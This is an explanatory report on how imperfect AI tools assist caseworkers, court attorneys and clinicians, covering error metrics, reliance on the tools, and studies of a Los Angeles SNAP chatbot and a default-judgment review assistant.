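# Imperfect AI tools alongside professionals in public services and clinical care

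## What imperfect AI tools do for professionals, and how their errors are counted

Government agencies, courts, hospitals and clinics now give many of their staff AI tools that help with individual cases. These tools may answer questions about benefit rules, estimate risks, raise alerts or write summaries, and their output is often wrong. The usual safeguard is a professional (a caseworker, judge, social worker, nurse or doctor) who reviews the output before it takes effect and remains responsible for the decision. Policy documents call this a "human in the loop". How well it works varies a good deal between settings, and the tool's overall error rate explains only part of the variation.

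A caseworker at a Los Angeles nonprofit might be advising an older client on the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, or food stamps), which helps low-income American households buy food. The client receives Social Security and wants to deduct the cost of travel to a medical appointment from the income that SNAP counts. A chatbot suggests an answer to the caseworker. The deduction is valid for this client, but would not be for someone under 60 with no legal disability. A chatbot that misses this distinction will wrongly reject the deduction, in an answer that reads as fluently as the correct one. The caseworker, who may have a dozen programmes to keep in mind, can repeat the chatbot's answer, overrule it or look up the rule. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) included this question in an experiment, reported in *LLMs in social services*, that showed some caseworkers correct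 suggestions and others incorrect ones.

### Forms of assistance

The Los Angeles chatbot answers questions using a large language model (LLM), an AI model that reads and writes text. The British Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a similar tool for asylum caseworkers, which finds and summarises information about conditions in claimants' countries. An error by either tool is a false or incomplete statement, which a professional with enough time can check against the rule or the source document.

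A risk score reduces a case to a number, such as the chance that a defendant will miss a court date. It is hard to check, since a score of 10% is not wrong just because the defendant then misses the date. Only a large set of cases can show whether the scores are accurate. A professional considering one family or one defendant can do little more than ask whether the tool lacked an important fact.

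A false alarm takes up staff attention, and frequent false alarms can lead staff to disregard correct alerts too, which clinicians call alert fatigue. When a tool misses a case, it shows no alert, so the professional has no cue to look again.

Tools that summarise or draft do some of a professional's reading or writing. The Home Office has a second tool that condenses the transcripts of asylum interviews. In *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing critical of the department, Alsherif and Deen (2026) object that such a tool can leave out facts that bear on the decision. A caseworker can spot an invented detail by comparing it with the transcript, but finding an omission means reading the whole transcript, which the summary was supposed to save them from doing.

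Some tools assign cases to human readers. In cancer screening, for instance, a tool can send low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two. An error then changes how many radiologists read a patient's images, and the radiologists may never see a statement from the tool that looks wrong.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the base rate

When a tool flags cases, four quantities describe its errors. Sensitivity is the share of true cases it catches. Specificity is the share of people without the condition it correctly clears. The base rate is how common the condition is among the people examined. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct, and it is often the most important number for the professional who has to act on a flag.

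A hypothetical hospital tool raises alerts for a serious infection with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Of 1,000 patients, 20 have the infection, a base rate of 2%.

| | Infected | Not infected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| No alert | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 alerts are right, a positive predictive value of about 16%. The general formula is:

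positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

With the numbers above, that is 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.098), or about 16%. If the hospital moves the same tool to a ward where 20% of patients have the infection, the value rises to about 69%. A figure from one clinic therefore does not apply to another with a different mix of patients. People also tend to forget the base rate when they judge a single case, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) examines how this neglect interacts with the tool's biases.

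Computer scientists call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision." Both terms appear in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of a tool for reviewing lawsuits that the defendant has not contested.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and complementarity

Over-reliance, also called automation bias, means following the tool when it is wrong. For example, a caseworker who knows that older clients can deduct medical travel might still pass on a chatbot's incorrect answer that the travel is not deductible.

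Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring the tool when it is right, as when a nurse dismisses a correct alert after a morning of false ones. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the ideas of over-reliance and under-reliance to Parasuraman and Riley, who wrote in 1997 of the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation.

Complementarity is a demanding standard that requires team accuracy (the share of cases the professional gets right when using the tool) to exceed both the professional's unaided accuracy and the tool's own accuracy. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) reanalysed seven sets of clinical data, including one from radiologists classifying knee scans. The radiologists were right in 76% of readings unaided and 77% with a simulated tool whose own accuracy was 80%. The tool helped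 them slightly, but they would have been right more often if they had followed it every time.

How often professionals agree with a tool doesn't, alone, show whether they rely on it appropriately. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that someone who accepts everything from an accurate tool will agree often and score well without telling good advice from bad. Agreement is also uninformative when the professional would have reached the same answer anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* therefore examines cases where the person's initial judgement differs from the tool's advice, to see which was right and whether the person switched.

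That method needs a record of the initial judgement, which most experiments obtain by asking participants for an answer, showing them the advice and asking again. This procedure may make people more independent than they would be at work, where they often see the tool's output first. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, so the findings also may not hold for an experienced judge or nurse. A randomised trial, which assigns people or cases by chance to be handled with or without the tool, does not need a record of first impressions. It measures the tool's average effect but does not identify which individual decisions the tool changed.

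### Why one accuracy figure says little

The hypothetical infection tool is right about 900 of 1,000 patients, an accuracy of 90%. A tool that never raised an alert would be useless, yet it would be right about 980 of them, an accuracy of 98%. It would score higher because accuracy gives a missed infection the same weight as an unnecessary blood test.

Errors in public services also differ in how much harm they do. If a caseworker wrongly tells a family that it does not qualify for food assistance, the family may never apply. Wrongly encouraging a family to apply wastes an afternoon, and does more harm if the agency later demands money back. The default-judgment study reports major and minor errors separately for this sort of reason. Gosciak and colleagues suggest that caseworkers should perhaps not use a chatbot at all for the most consequential questions, such as eligibility.

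Errors are also more common in some kinds of cases than in others. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, a test of 13 general-purpose models on SNAP questions in June 2026, found average accuracy of about 70% on student eligibility but 53% on who counts as a member of the household. The models did badly when the answer depended on local office procedure, a recent change in the law, or the interaction of several rules. Weaker models mostly struggled at the same stages of the benefits process as stronger ones, but did worse. In child welfare, *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) reports that LLMs could not correctly identify which of a Canadian agency's case notes were relevant to a family's goals, and that they did worse as cases grew more complex. Average accuracy over all cases will therefore overstate how well a tool performs for staff who mainly consult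 it about difficult ones.

A third problem is that the tool and the professional may be wrong about the same cases, which weakens the case for human review. If each erred in 20% of cases and their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only 4%, but independence is a poor assumption. In one study that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed, 21 endoscopists judged video clips of bowel lesions before and after seeing a real tool's advice. Their initial judgement was wrong in 14% of readings where the tool was right and in 48% where the tool was wrong. Both were wrong in 13% of all readings, about twice what independent errors would have produced. The benefits questions show a similar overlap. Unaided caseworkers scored 49% on the whole test but 38% on a set of questions that LLMs had answered incorrectly.

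Overlapping errors make human review less effective, but it is still useful. The endoscopists' final judgements were right in 80% of readings, compared with 77% for their unaided judgements and 73% for the tool.

### Four levels of evidence

Studies of these tools measure results at four levels: the tool alone, the professional using the tool in a test, decisions in real work, and outcomes for patients or claimants. Success at one level is only weak evidence of success at the next.

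Testing the tool alone requires only a set of questions or past cases with known answers, but the format of the test can affect the score. Nava, the company that built the Los Angeles chatbot, offers a tool that scored 85% on multiple-choice questions about SNAP. When Gosciak and colleagues gave it a subset of the questions in open-ended form, which is closer to how a caseworker would ask, it scored 76%. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) observe in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that a standalone score cannot show what happens once a person has access to the tool.

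Testing professionals with the tool shows how they respond to it, but under artificial conditions. The Los Angeles caseworkers answered 45 prepared questions with no client waiting, and they did not have to phrase their own queries for the chatbot. Much of the medical evidence also comes from artificial conditions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that nearly half of clinical AI studies rely on simulated scenarios instead of data from real patients.

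Studies of real work record what professionals prescribe, refer, grant or refuse. They can also detect changes over time, which a short test will miss. Staff may grow more deferential to a tool, learn to ignore it, or lose some of their own skill, so its effect in the first week may differ from its effect after a year. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

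Outcomes are the hardest to change, because the tool affects them only through the professional's decision, and many other things in a patient's or claimant's life affect them too. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics. Expert reviewers gave better ratings to the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians who had an LLM checking their work. Yet treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, against 2.0% in the comparison group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Nobody could have inferred this result from the ratings. The tool may still be useful, since failure was rare in both groups, which left little room for improvement, and the adjusted estimate favoured the tool, though it was also compatible with no effect.

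### Deployed tools and the strongest models

The strongest AI models of late 2026 are far more capable than those of two years earlier, but agencies and clinics often keep older models in service, so the newest models' benchmark scores may not reflect the tools that professionals use. According to Alsherif and Deen, both Home Office asylum tools use GPT-4o. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the Kenyan tool also used it in its trial.

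The delay is understandable, because an organisation that has tested and approved one model must repeat much of that work before it adopts another, which may bring new errors along with its improvements. Suppliers accommodate this by keeping older models available. Under the retirement schedule that Microsoft publishes for its American government cloud, a November 2024 version of GPT-4o was due to remain available until October 2026, and GPT-4.1, from April 2025, stays available until October 2027. Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026) announced in September that GPT-5.6 had reached the same cloud, but agencies do not have to switch to it.

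The model is also only one part of a tool. In the SNAP test by Vals AI, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 23% of questions correctly by itself and 50% when it could search the web and ask follow-up questions. The best result with both aids was 72%, from Claude Fable 5. Vals AI has since retired the test because scores had levelled off, so these figures describe the models of June 2026. They cannot be compared with the 85% for Nava's chatbot, which comes from different questions about a single state's rules.

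In medicine, specialised AI tools can score lower than general-purpose models. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* describes a *Nature Medicine* study that compared two clinical tools already in use, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. According to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, GPT scored 88% on realistic health conversations, while the clinical tools scored 63% and 61%. A hospital that assumed its clinical tool was 88% accurate would underestimate the tool's errors by a factor of about three. The comparison is contested, and the medical correspondent Simon Spichak notes that both general and specialised models have had few independent evaluations and that there is little real-world data on whether either improves patients' health.

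## A chatbot for benefits caseworkers in Los Angeles

Applying for SNAP means filling in a long form and documenting income, expenses and household circumstances, and many applicants turn to a nonprofit for help. Its caseworkers advise clients on whether applying is worthwhile and may help them submit the application. Eligibility workers at a government agency then decide who receives benefits. They have more training in SNAP than the caseworkers and far fewer programmes to learn. The agency can correct a mistake in an application, but it has no chance to help a client who doesn't apply because a caseworker wrongly advised against it.

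Nonprofit caseworkers have to be generalists. According to Nava's *Introducing our pilot with Imagine LA* (2025), the online reference many of them use in Los Angeles covers nearly 40 benefit programmes and tax credits, and learning how these work can take years.

Nava designed its chatbot to answer caseworkers' questions while they are with a client. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds the passages in policy manuals that most closely match the question and gives them to an LLM. The model writes a short answer in plain language and lists the paragraphs it used. The software then copies those paragraphs from the source and shows them below the answer, with links. Nava's *Building a trustworthy AI chatbot* explains that this guards against invented quotations, because the model does not write them itself. Nava also instructs the model to say it doesn't know when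 the documents don't contain an answer. The model's answer can still be wrong, since it may rely on the wrong passage or misread the right one.

### The experiment

Gosciak and colleagues wanted to know how caseworkers' accuracy changes with the accuracy of a chatbot. A trial of one live chatbot could not show this, so they set the chatbot's accuracy themselves.

The researchers first built a benchmark of 770 multiple-choice questions about CalFresh, California's version of SNAP. They chose topics from state auditors' data on errors in real SNAP cases. GPT-4 drafted questions about the common errors, and specialists who had audited SNAP cases for two states revised the drafts. Two specialists confirmed each answer. The resulting test was hard, and caseworkers who took it said on average that about half the questions resembled situations they encountered with clients.

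The researchers then put the questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, using the instructions from Nava's chatbot. For each question, they kept the most helpful correct reply and, if there was one, the most plausible incorrect reply. The final tests used 89 questions, 35 of which had a usable incorrect reply.

Between May and July 2025, 125 caseworkers answered 45 questions each. The researchers asked them not to consult Google, a chatbot or any other aid. Thirty-one caseworkers, chosen at random, saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a suggestion with every question. Their suggestions were set at one of ten accuracy levels, from 24 of 45 correct (53%) to all 45 correct.

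| Suggestions shown | Caseworkers | Average accuracy of suggestions | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | – | 49% |
| Low accuracy (53–73%) | 26 | 63% | 57.1% |
| Medium accuracy (80–93%) | 17 | 87% | 73.2% |
| High accuracy (96–100%) | 51 | 98% | 76.3% |

The third column is calculated from the number of caseworkers at each level. In all three groups, the caseworkers did better than their unaided colleagues but worse than the suggestions they saw, so the pairing did not achieve complementarity.

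Suggestions with an average accuracy of 63% still helped because the incorrect ones often replaced answers that would have been wrong anyway. Of the 35 questions with an incorrect suggestion, 20 were hard ones that most unaided caseworkers also got wrong. This overlap makes caseworkers less able to catch the tool's errors, but it also means those errors do less harm.

Caseworkers who saw the suggestions took about as long per question as those who did not, with medians of 37 and 38 seconds. Those who saw the suggestions reported slightly less mental effort, but the difference was not statistically significant.

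After the test, the researchers asked the caseworkers to estimate how many of the suggestions had been correct. The correlation between these estimates and the true accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Caseworkers who had seen a flawless chatbot were hardly more likely to rate it highly than those whose chatbot was wrong almost half the time. They also didn't agree significantly more often with the better chatbots. The best predictor of whether caseworkers would accept a suggestion was how often they had accepted earlier ones, which suggests that reliance was mostly a personal habit.

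### The under-reliance plateau

Caseworkers in the high-accuracy group could have averaged 98% by copying the chatbot, but they averaged 76%. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". Caseworkers' scores began to lag behind the chatbot's when its accuracy reached about 80%, and the gap was wide above 90%. On hard questions, where the gap was widest, caseworkers who saw only correct suggestions still got about a third of the answers wrong, although their 65% accuracy was nearly three times the unaided figure of 22%.

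The researchers attribute the gap to a lack of trust. Inattention cannot explain much of it. Although 37% of participants failed a mid-test check of whether they were reading instructions closely, those who passed scored almost the same with high-accuracy suggestions (77%).

The gap is well established, but the flattening of the curve is less certain. Between the medium and high groups, the chatbot's average accuracy rose by 11 points and the caseworkers' by 3. But the medium group had just 17 people, and a straight line fits the individual scores about as well as three separate averages do. On that line, each extra point of chatbot accuracy adds about 0.57 points to the caseworker's. Replacing a chatbot that is right 85% of the time with a perfect one would then add about 8 points, or less if the curve flattens. A newer model would therefore raise caseworkers' accuracy by less than the gain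 in its benchmark score.

Gosciak and colleagues conclude that, as chatbots improve, caseworkers not using correct advice will be a much larger problem than caseworkers following incorrect advice. This is right as a count of errors, because an excellent chatbot rarely gives wrong advice. The conclusion is less clear for the chatbots that agencies have now, and it depends on the kind of question.

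### How accurate a tool has to be

Whether a tool helps depends on its own accuracy and on three facts about the professional: how often they are right unaided, after right advice, and after wrong advice. Suppose the tool is right with probability *q*. The professional then receives right advice in a share *q* of cases and wrong advice in the remaining 1 − *q*. Adding up the correct decisions from both gives:

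team accuracy = *q* × (accuracy after right advice) + (1 − *q*) × (accuracy after wrong advice)

The tool breaks even when team accuracy equals unaided accuracy. Setting the two equal and solving for *q* gives:

break-even *q* = (unaided − after wrong) ÷ (after right − after wrong)

The top of the fraction is how much wrong advice lowers a person's accuracy, and the bottom is the difference between their accuracy after right advice and after wrong advice. Someone who follows every suggestion is always right after right advice and always wrong after wrong advice, so to break even the tool has to be as accurate as that person is unaided. Someone who spots every wrong suggestion loses no accuracy from it, so the break-even is zero and any tool that is sometimes useful is good enough. In general, a tool can be less accurate if the professionals using it are better at rejecting bad advice.

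Gosciak and colleagues published the three accuracy figures for the 35 questions that had both a correct and an incorrect suggestion. They did not publish break-even values, so those in the last column below are calculated from their data.

| Difficulty | Questions | Unaided | After right advice | After wrong advice | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
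| Medium | 11 | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard | 20 | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |

For easy questions, the calculation is (75.0 − 29.7) ÷ (85.4 − 29.7), or 45.3 ÷ 55.7. Right advice raises a caseworker's accuracy by about 10 percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by 45, so it takes more than four right suggestions to make up for one wrong one. On hard questions, one right suggestion makes up for almost five wrong ones. Unaided caseworkers scored only 22% on those questions, roughly what they would get by guessing among four or five options, so they had little accuracy to lose.

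The same chatbot can therefore raise caseworkers' accuracy on some questions and lower it on others. Their accuracy on easy questions would rise from 75% to 77% with a chatbot that was right on 85% of them, but fall to 72% with one that was right on 76%. On hard questions, either level of chatbot accuracy would more than double caseworkers' accuracy. A chatbot is probably more accurate on easy questions than on hard ones, which would reduce the risk of harm, but an agency would have to test this.

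The 81% figure is the least reliable of the three because it rests on only four questions. Among caseworkers who passed the attention check, it rises to 86%, while the medium and hard figures barely change (55% and 16%). The way the researchers sorted the questions also introduces a bias. They classed questions as easy or hard using the scores of the same unaided caseworkers whose accuracy enters the formula, so a question that this small group happened to answer well would look easier than it is. The true break-even is therefore likely to be somewhat below 81% for easy questions and somewhat above 17% for hard ones. The values are so far apart that their order is unlikely to change.

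The formula also assumes that a tool's overall accuracy doesn't change how people respond to a right or wrong suggestion. The experiment supports this, because the chatbot's overall accuracy made practically no difference to the caseworker's answer once the researchers accounted for whether the suggestion was correct and how hard the question was. But the test was a single sitting, and people's responses may change over months of use.

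Finally, the formula counts every error equally, so an agency that considers some errors more harmful than others would want to calculate a separate break-even point for each kind.

The plateau follows from the same arithmetic. With a perfect tool, *q* equals 1 and team accuracy equals accuracy after right advice, which is the most that improving the model can achieve. Further gains require a change in how people respond, and it is hard to get them to accept more right advice without also accepting more wrong advice. Warnings about a chatbot's limits may make caseworkers reject its correct answers too. Source citations, which the experiment left out, might work better because they give caseworkers a way to tell good answers from bad.

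### Test conditions and the real chatbot

The test probably made the chatbot look more useful than it would be in practice. Its questions came with four or five possible answers, one of them always correct, but real clients' questions come without options. The 37 seconds per question also excludes the time needed to write a prompt. Nava's own chatbot scored 85% on multiple-choice questions but 76% on open ones, often because its answers focused on minor points and did not address the question. On the straight-line fit, caseworkers would score about 70% and 65% with chatbots at those two levels of accuracy. Both are well above 49%, but the gain is about a quarter smaller when the questions are more realistic.

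The ban on other aids matters just as much, because at work nearly two-thirds of these caseworkers use Google at least once a day and many ask colleagues. The unaided score of 49% measures what they know by heart, and they should do better when they can look things up. A higher score without the chatbot raises the break-even accuracy, unless looking things up also helps them catch the chatbot's errors. The experiment cannot show which effect is larger.

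Other features of the study put the chatbot at a disadvantage. Its incorrect suggestions were the most plausible ones the researchers could find, and the caseworkers could not see the policy quotations that Nava's real chatbot displays. The researchers did not measure outcomes for clients, such as whether more of them received SNAP.

### The 14-week pilot

Nava also tried the chatbot in ordinary work, during a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. Chen, Esposito and colleagues describe the pilot in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*. The evaluation is partly Nava's own, since Chen leads evaluation at the company. Chen and the university researchers who worked on the pilot also co-authored the experiment.

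Use of the chatbot was voluntary and light. About 65% of the caseworkers with access tried it, and they sent an average of 14 prompts each, or one a week. Use declined over the 14 weeks, but it declined less at sites where managers kept promoting the chatbot and staff had taken an active part in training. It was also higher at organisations that see many new clients quickly than at those that work with the same families for a long time.

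Nava's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) reports why some caseworkers hesitated to use the chatbot or stopped using it. Some ran benefit checks only once or twice a month and forgot it existed. Others wanted details of local shelters and hotlines, which it did not have, or worried that its rules were out of date. Some felt they already knew the answer.

Nava lists this last reason as a barrier to use, but the experiment suggests that it may also be a safeguard. In the experiment, a suggestion appeared beside every question, and wrong suggestions did the most damage on questions that caseworkers would have answered correctly by themselves. Caseworkers who consult a chatbot only when they are unsure avoid much of that damage and keep most of the benefit, but only if they know when they are unsure, which neither study tested.

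Satisfaction was mixed. Some 40% of respondents were keen to recommend the chatbot to colleagues, and the overall score implies that about 29% were unenthusiastic. Evidence on whether it made caseworkers' jobs easier was inconclusive because the sample was small and few people answered the final survey. Chen and colleagues estimate that the chatbot improves accuracy by 40% on average, but this figure comes from the experiment, not from answers given to real clients. It is also a relative gain, equal to about 20 percentage points on a base of 49%.

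Nava has since moved on to tools that do more of the caseworker's work. Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers’ service delivery* (2026) describes one that fills in a benefits application from an organisation's records while the caseworker talks to the client. The caseworker then corrects and approves the form. Reviewing a completed form is a different task from weighing a suggestion, so the chatbot's break-even figures do not automatically apply to this tool.

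### AI in state benefits agencies

State agencies are under much greater pressure than nonprofits to adopt AI. The federal government has always paid the full cost of SNAP benefits. From October 2027, under a July 2025 federal budget law known as H.R. 1, a state with a payment error rate of 6% or more will generally have to pay between 5% and 15% of that cost. The rate combines overpayments and underpayments, and most of the errors are unintentional. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that the national rate was 10.62% in fiscal year 2025. The American Public Human Services Association, which represents the agencies, counts 36 states that may have to start paying in its *Special Statement Fiscal Year 2025 SNAP Payment Error Rates*.

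In May and June 2026 the association and the Urban Institute, a research organisation, surveyed the state agencies, and 39 replied. APHSA's *State Strategies to Improve SNAP Payment Accuracy* reports that 32 of them were using or considering AI or automation to reduce errors, a broad category that includes plans as well as working systems. More specifically, 16 states already had tools to flag high-risk cases for a second look, and another 15 were considering them. Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia are among the states that have invested in AI to analyse cases and flag possible problems.

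Unlike the Los Angeles chatbot, these tools look for mistakes in cases that an eligibility worker is handling, and a flag can delay an applicant's case or lead to a demand for more documents. Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated two versions in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*. A statistical risk score ranks cases by how likely they are to contain an error, but the reviewer still has to find it. An LLM that reads the case file can point to a specific discrepancy, such as wages that do not match a pay stub, though it cannot detect income from a job the applicant never mentioned.

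In the simulation, 27 jurisdictions start with an error rate of 6% or more. Risk scores alone bring 25 of them below 6%, LLM flags alone bring 19, and using both brings 26. Reviewing by risk score alone typically takes about seven times as much staff time as using both. But these results rest on assumptions about a tool that nobody has yet shown to work. Chohlas-Wood assumes that the LLM flags 80% of the errors visible in a file, that 80% of its flags are right, and that reviewers fix 80% of the real errors it flags, in five minutes each. If the LLM can detect only a narrower range of errors, its flags alone bring just 14 jurisdictions below 6%.

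The simulation also assumes that a false flag wastes five minutes of a reviewer's time and does no other harm, which looks optimistic given the Los Angeles experiment. On the 35 questions with incorrect suggestions, those suggestions cut caseworkers' accuracy from 38% to about 19%. Experienced reviewers with the case file in front of them may resist bad advice better than nonprofit staff answering from memory, but some will still accept a false flag and turn a correct payment into an incorrect one. Chohlas-Wood recommends pilots that measure how accurately reviewers resolve flags, how long applicants wait, and how much extra paperwork applicants face.

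Some states also let the public use AI tools directly. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* describes chatbots that answer questions about eligibility for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. No caseworker checks the answers before people act on them. The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) reviewed SNAP chatbots in other states and found that some struggled with nuanced eligibility questions and performed inconsistently in Spanish.

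An older case from Arkansas shows what can happen when an agency does not understand its own system. The state used an algorithm to set how many hours of home care Medicaid would pay for, and thousands of residents lost hours. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who successfully sued over it, told Axios that the state had not projected the size of the cuts and that nobody on its staff could explain how the algorithm worked for more than a year and a half.

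## Reviewing default judgments in a Los Angeles court

Attorneys who review debt cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County have the relevant documents in front of them, unlike the benefits caseworkers in the Los Angeles experiment, who had to judge a chatbot's suggestions from memory. But the attorneys have very little time to read the documents. A Stanford University team has worked with the court's judges and attorneys to build the Default Assistant, a tool that searches the file and quotes the passages behind each of its recommendations.

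Many of these cases begin when a lender writes off an unpaid debt and sells it to a debt buyer, which then tries to collect it. If the debt buyer sues and the defendant does not respond in time, the debt buyer can ask for a default judgment, a ruling in its favour without a trial. Debt Collection Lab, which studies such lawsuits, notes that the debt buyer may then take money from the defendant's wages or bank account.

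Only 6% of defendants in the court's debt collection cases respond. California's Legislative Analyst's Office explains that defendants usually have no lawyer and often do not know how to reply, particularly if they are unaware that someone has bought their debt. With nobody arguing the other side, the court's review is often the only check on the creditor. The court sends its staff as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment a year. The Stanford researchers estimate that attorneys have about four minutes to check each file, which averages 55 pages, against more than a dozen legal requirements.

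### Errors in judgments already granted

The researchers first audited 188 cases that debt buyers had filed in 2023 and 2024 and won by default. According to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 4% had a major defect that should have prevented judgment, such as a lawsuit filed after the legal deadline. In 10%, the court should have reduced the sum awarded, and in 32% the plaintiff should have corrected errors before judgment. About half the sample came from requests for judgment, so it could have included refusals. The court had refused none of these requests on the grounds the audit covered, although six had major defects.

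The audit's 4% figure is uncertain because it represents only seven or eight of 188 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 8%. Three law students assessed each case file, and the majority decided. On two of the seven requirements, they agreed only moderately more often than chance, so some of the errors are open to argument. The students also spent 14 minutes on each case, over three times as long as the court's attorneys have.

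Even so, 4% of 30,000 requests would be 1,200 wrongful judgments a year, if other debt cases resemble those in the audit. A tool for this court therefore has to leave fewer people with wrongful judgments than four minutes of unaided reading does, but it can still make some errors.

### How the Default Assistant works

Lawyers on the team worked with the court to define seven requirements and divided each into sub-requirements. For the date of last payment, for example, the complaint must state the date, a sworn declaration must contain evidence for it, and the plaintiff must have sued within four years of it. A case that fails any sub-requirement fails that requirement.

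Software converts the filings to text and stores them page by page. The tool then takes four steps for each sub-requirement:

1. The software retrieves the four or ten pages that best match the question.
2. An LLM, GPT-4.1, picks out the quotations and tables on those pages that bear on the answer.
3. The software looks for each quotation in the original filing and replaces the model's version with the exact text. It discards any quotation it cannot find.
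4. The LLM receives the remaining quotations and writes a recommendation, "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with a short explanation that cites them.

The reviewer sees the recommendation, the explanation and the quotations together, and can open the filing at the cited page with the passage highlighted. In one example, the tool recommends "satisfied" for the requirement that the complaint state a date of last payment. It quotes the sentence on page 2 that gives the date as December 4, 2022, which a reviewer can confirm in seconds.

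Copying quotations from the source prevents invented ones, as in Nava's chatbot, though the LLM can still misread a real quotation. Tools without such a step can be much less reliable. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested AI agents that write research reports and found that 39% to 77% of their citations passed a fact check, depending on the model.

### The experiment with law students

The researchers recruited 66 law students and gave them 80 minutes of training, designed with one of the court's attorneys. Each student then reviewed 12 real cases, with up to ten minutes for each. All the students had the same checklist of requirements. A randomly chosen group, who did half of the reviews, also saw the tool's recommendations.

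Students with the tool were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement. Their accuracy was about 94%, compared with about 88% for students without it, and they took about 37 seconds per requirement, compared with about 49. The table covers 204 reviews in each group.

| Requirement | Reviews with a defect | Unaided accuracy | Tool alone | Team accuracy | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
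| Date of last payment, and lawsuit filed in time | 32 | 78% | 87% | 88% | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 86% | 94% | 95% | 30% |
| Debtor's last known address | 19 | 85% | 89% | 92% | 31% |
| Every owner of the debt since the write-off | 6 | 88% | 92% | 93% | 18% |
| Proof that the defendant agreed to the debt | 0 | 95% | 96% | 98% | 7% |
| Valid sworn declaration | 0 | 97% | 98% | 99% | 30% |
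| Sum requested matches the complaint | 18 | 90% | 93% | 91% | 24% |

Accuracy improved most on the first three requirements, where students made 47% to 62% fewer errors. All three involve searching many pages for a specific fact, which is slow to find but quick to confirm. The tool saved less time on tracing the owners of a debt, because that takes more reasoning, and on finding proof of agreement, because that is usually in a predictable place.

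Students working with the tool were more accurate than the tool alone on six of the seven requirements, but only by one to three percentage points. The researchers did not show these differences to be statistically significant, so this is weak evidence of complementarity. Still, the students kept nearly all of the tool's advantage, whereas the benefits caseworkers were much less accurate than their chatbot.

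Only about 6% of the requirements checked had a defect, so a reviewer who approved everything unread would also have been right about 94% of the time. Most of the errors the tool prevented were unfounded rejections. The published rates imply that, when checking the date of last payment, unaided students caught 29 of 32 defects but rejected about 42 valid claims, while students with the tool caught 31 and rejected about 23. Fewer unfounded rejections help creditors with valid claims, but the court's own problem is that it approves too many default judgments.

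Unaided students caught defects serious enough to prevent judgment in 8 of 11 reviews, and aided students caught them in 9 of 11. The clearest benefit to defendants came when students compared the sum requested with the sum in the complaint. Aided students caught 17 of 18 mismatches, while unaided students caught 11. Accuracy on that requirement hardly changed, because aided students also rejected a few more valid requests. These numbers are small, and some cases are counted more than once.

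The unaided students were also far stricter than the court, which had approved all six seriously defective requests in its half of the audit. The students' checklist and extra time may explain much of that difference, and the court could adopt a checklist without any AI. The experiment did not test that explanation, since no group worked under the court's usual conditions.

To check for over-reliance, the researchers looked at the recommendations that were wrong, about 7% of the total, and compared how many the aided students corrected with how many of the same items unaided students got right. Aided students corrected most of the tool's mistakes, but they generally got fewer of these items right than unaided students, who had not seen the wrong recommendations. The losses came to a few cases per requirement, and the gains from correct recommendations outweighed them.

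### Whether quotations help reviewers catch errors

Every aided student saw quotations along with the recommendations, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the quotations from that of the recommendations. The researchers included quotations based on earlier work, particularly two studies.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an AI's explanation improves decisions only if it lets a person check the answer. A highlighted route through a maze does this, because anyone can follow it to the exit even though finding it is slow. Most explanations, such as a list of the factors that most influenced a prediction, do not. Of the 29 experimental tasks the paper compares, only five came with explanations that people could use to check the answer. In all five, person and AI together did better than either alone.

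The second study gives more qualified support. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 members of the public hard factual questions with an AI's answers, half of them wrong. People agreed with 78% of the wrong answers when they saw the answer alone, 68% when it came with links to sources, and 77% when it came with both links and a written explanation. The Default Assistant also supplies a written explanation, which may offset some of the benefit of its quotations.

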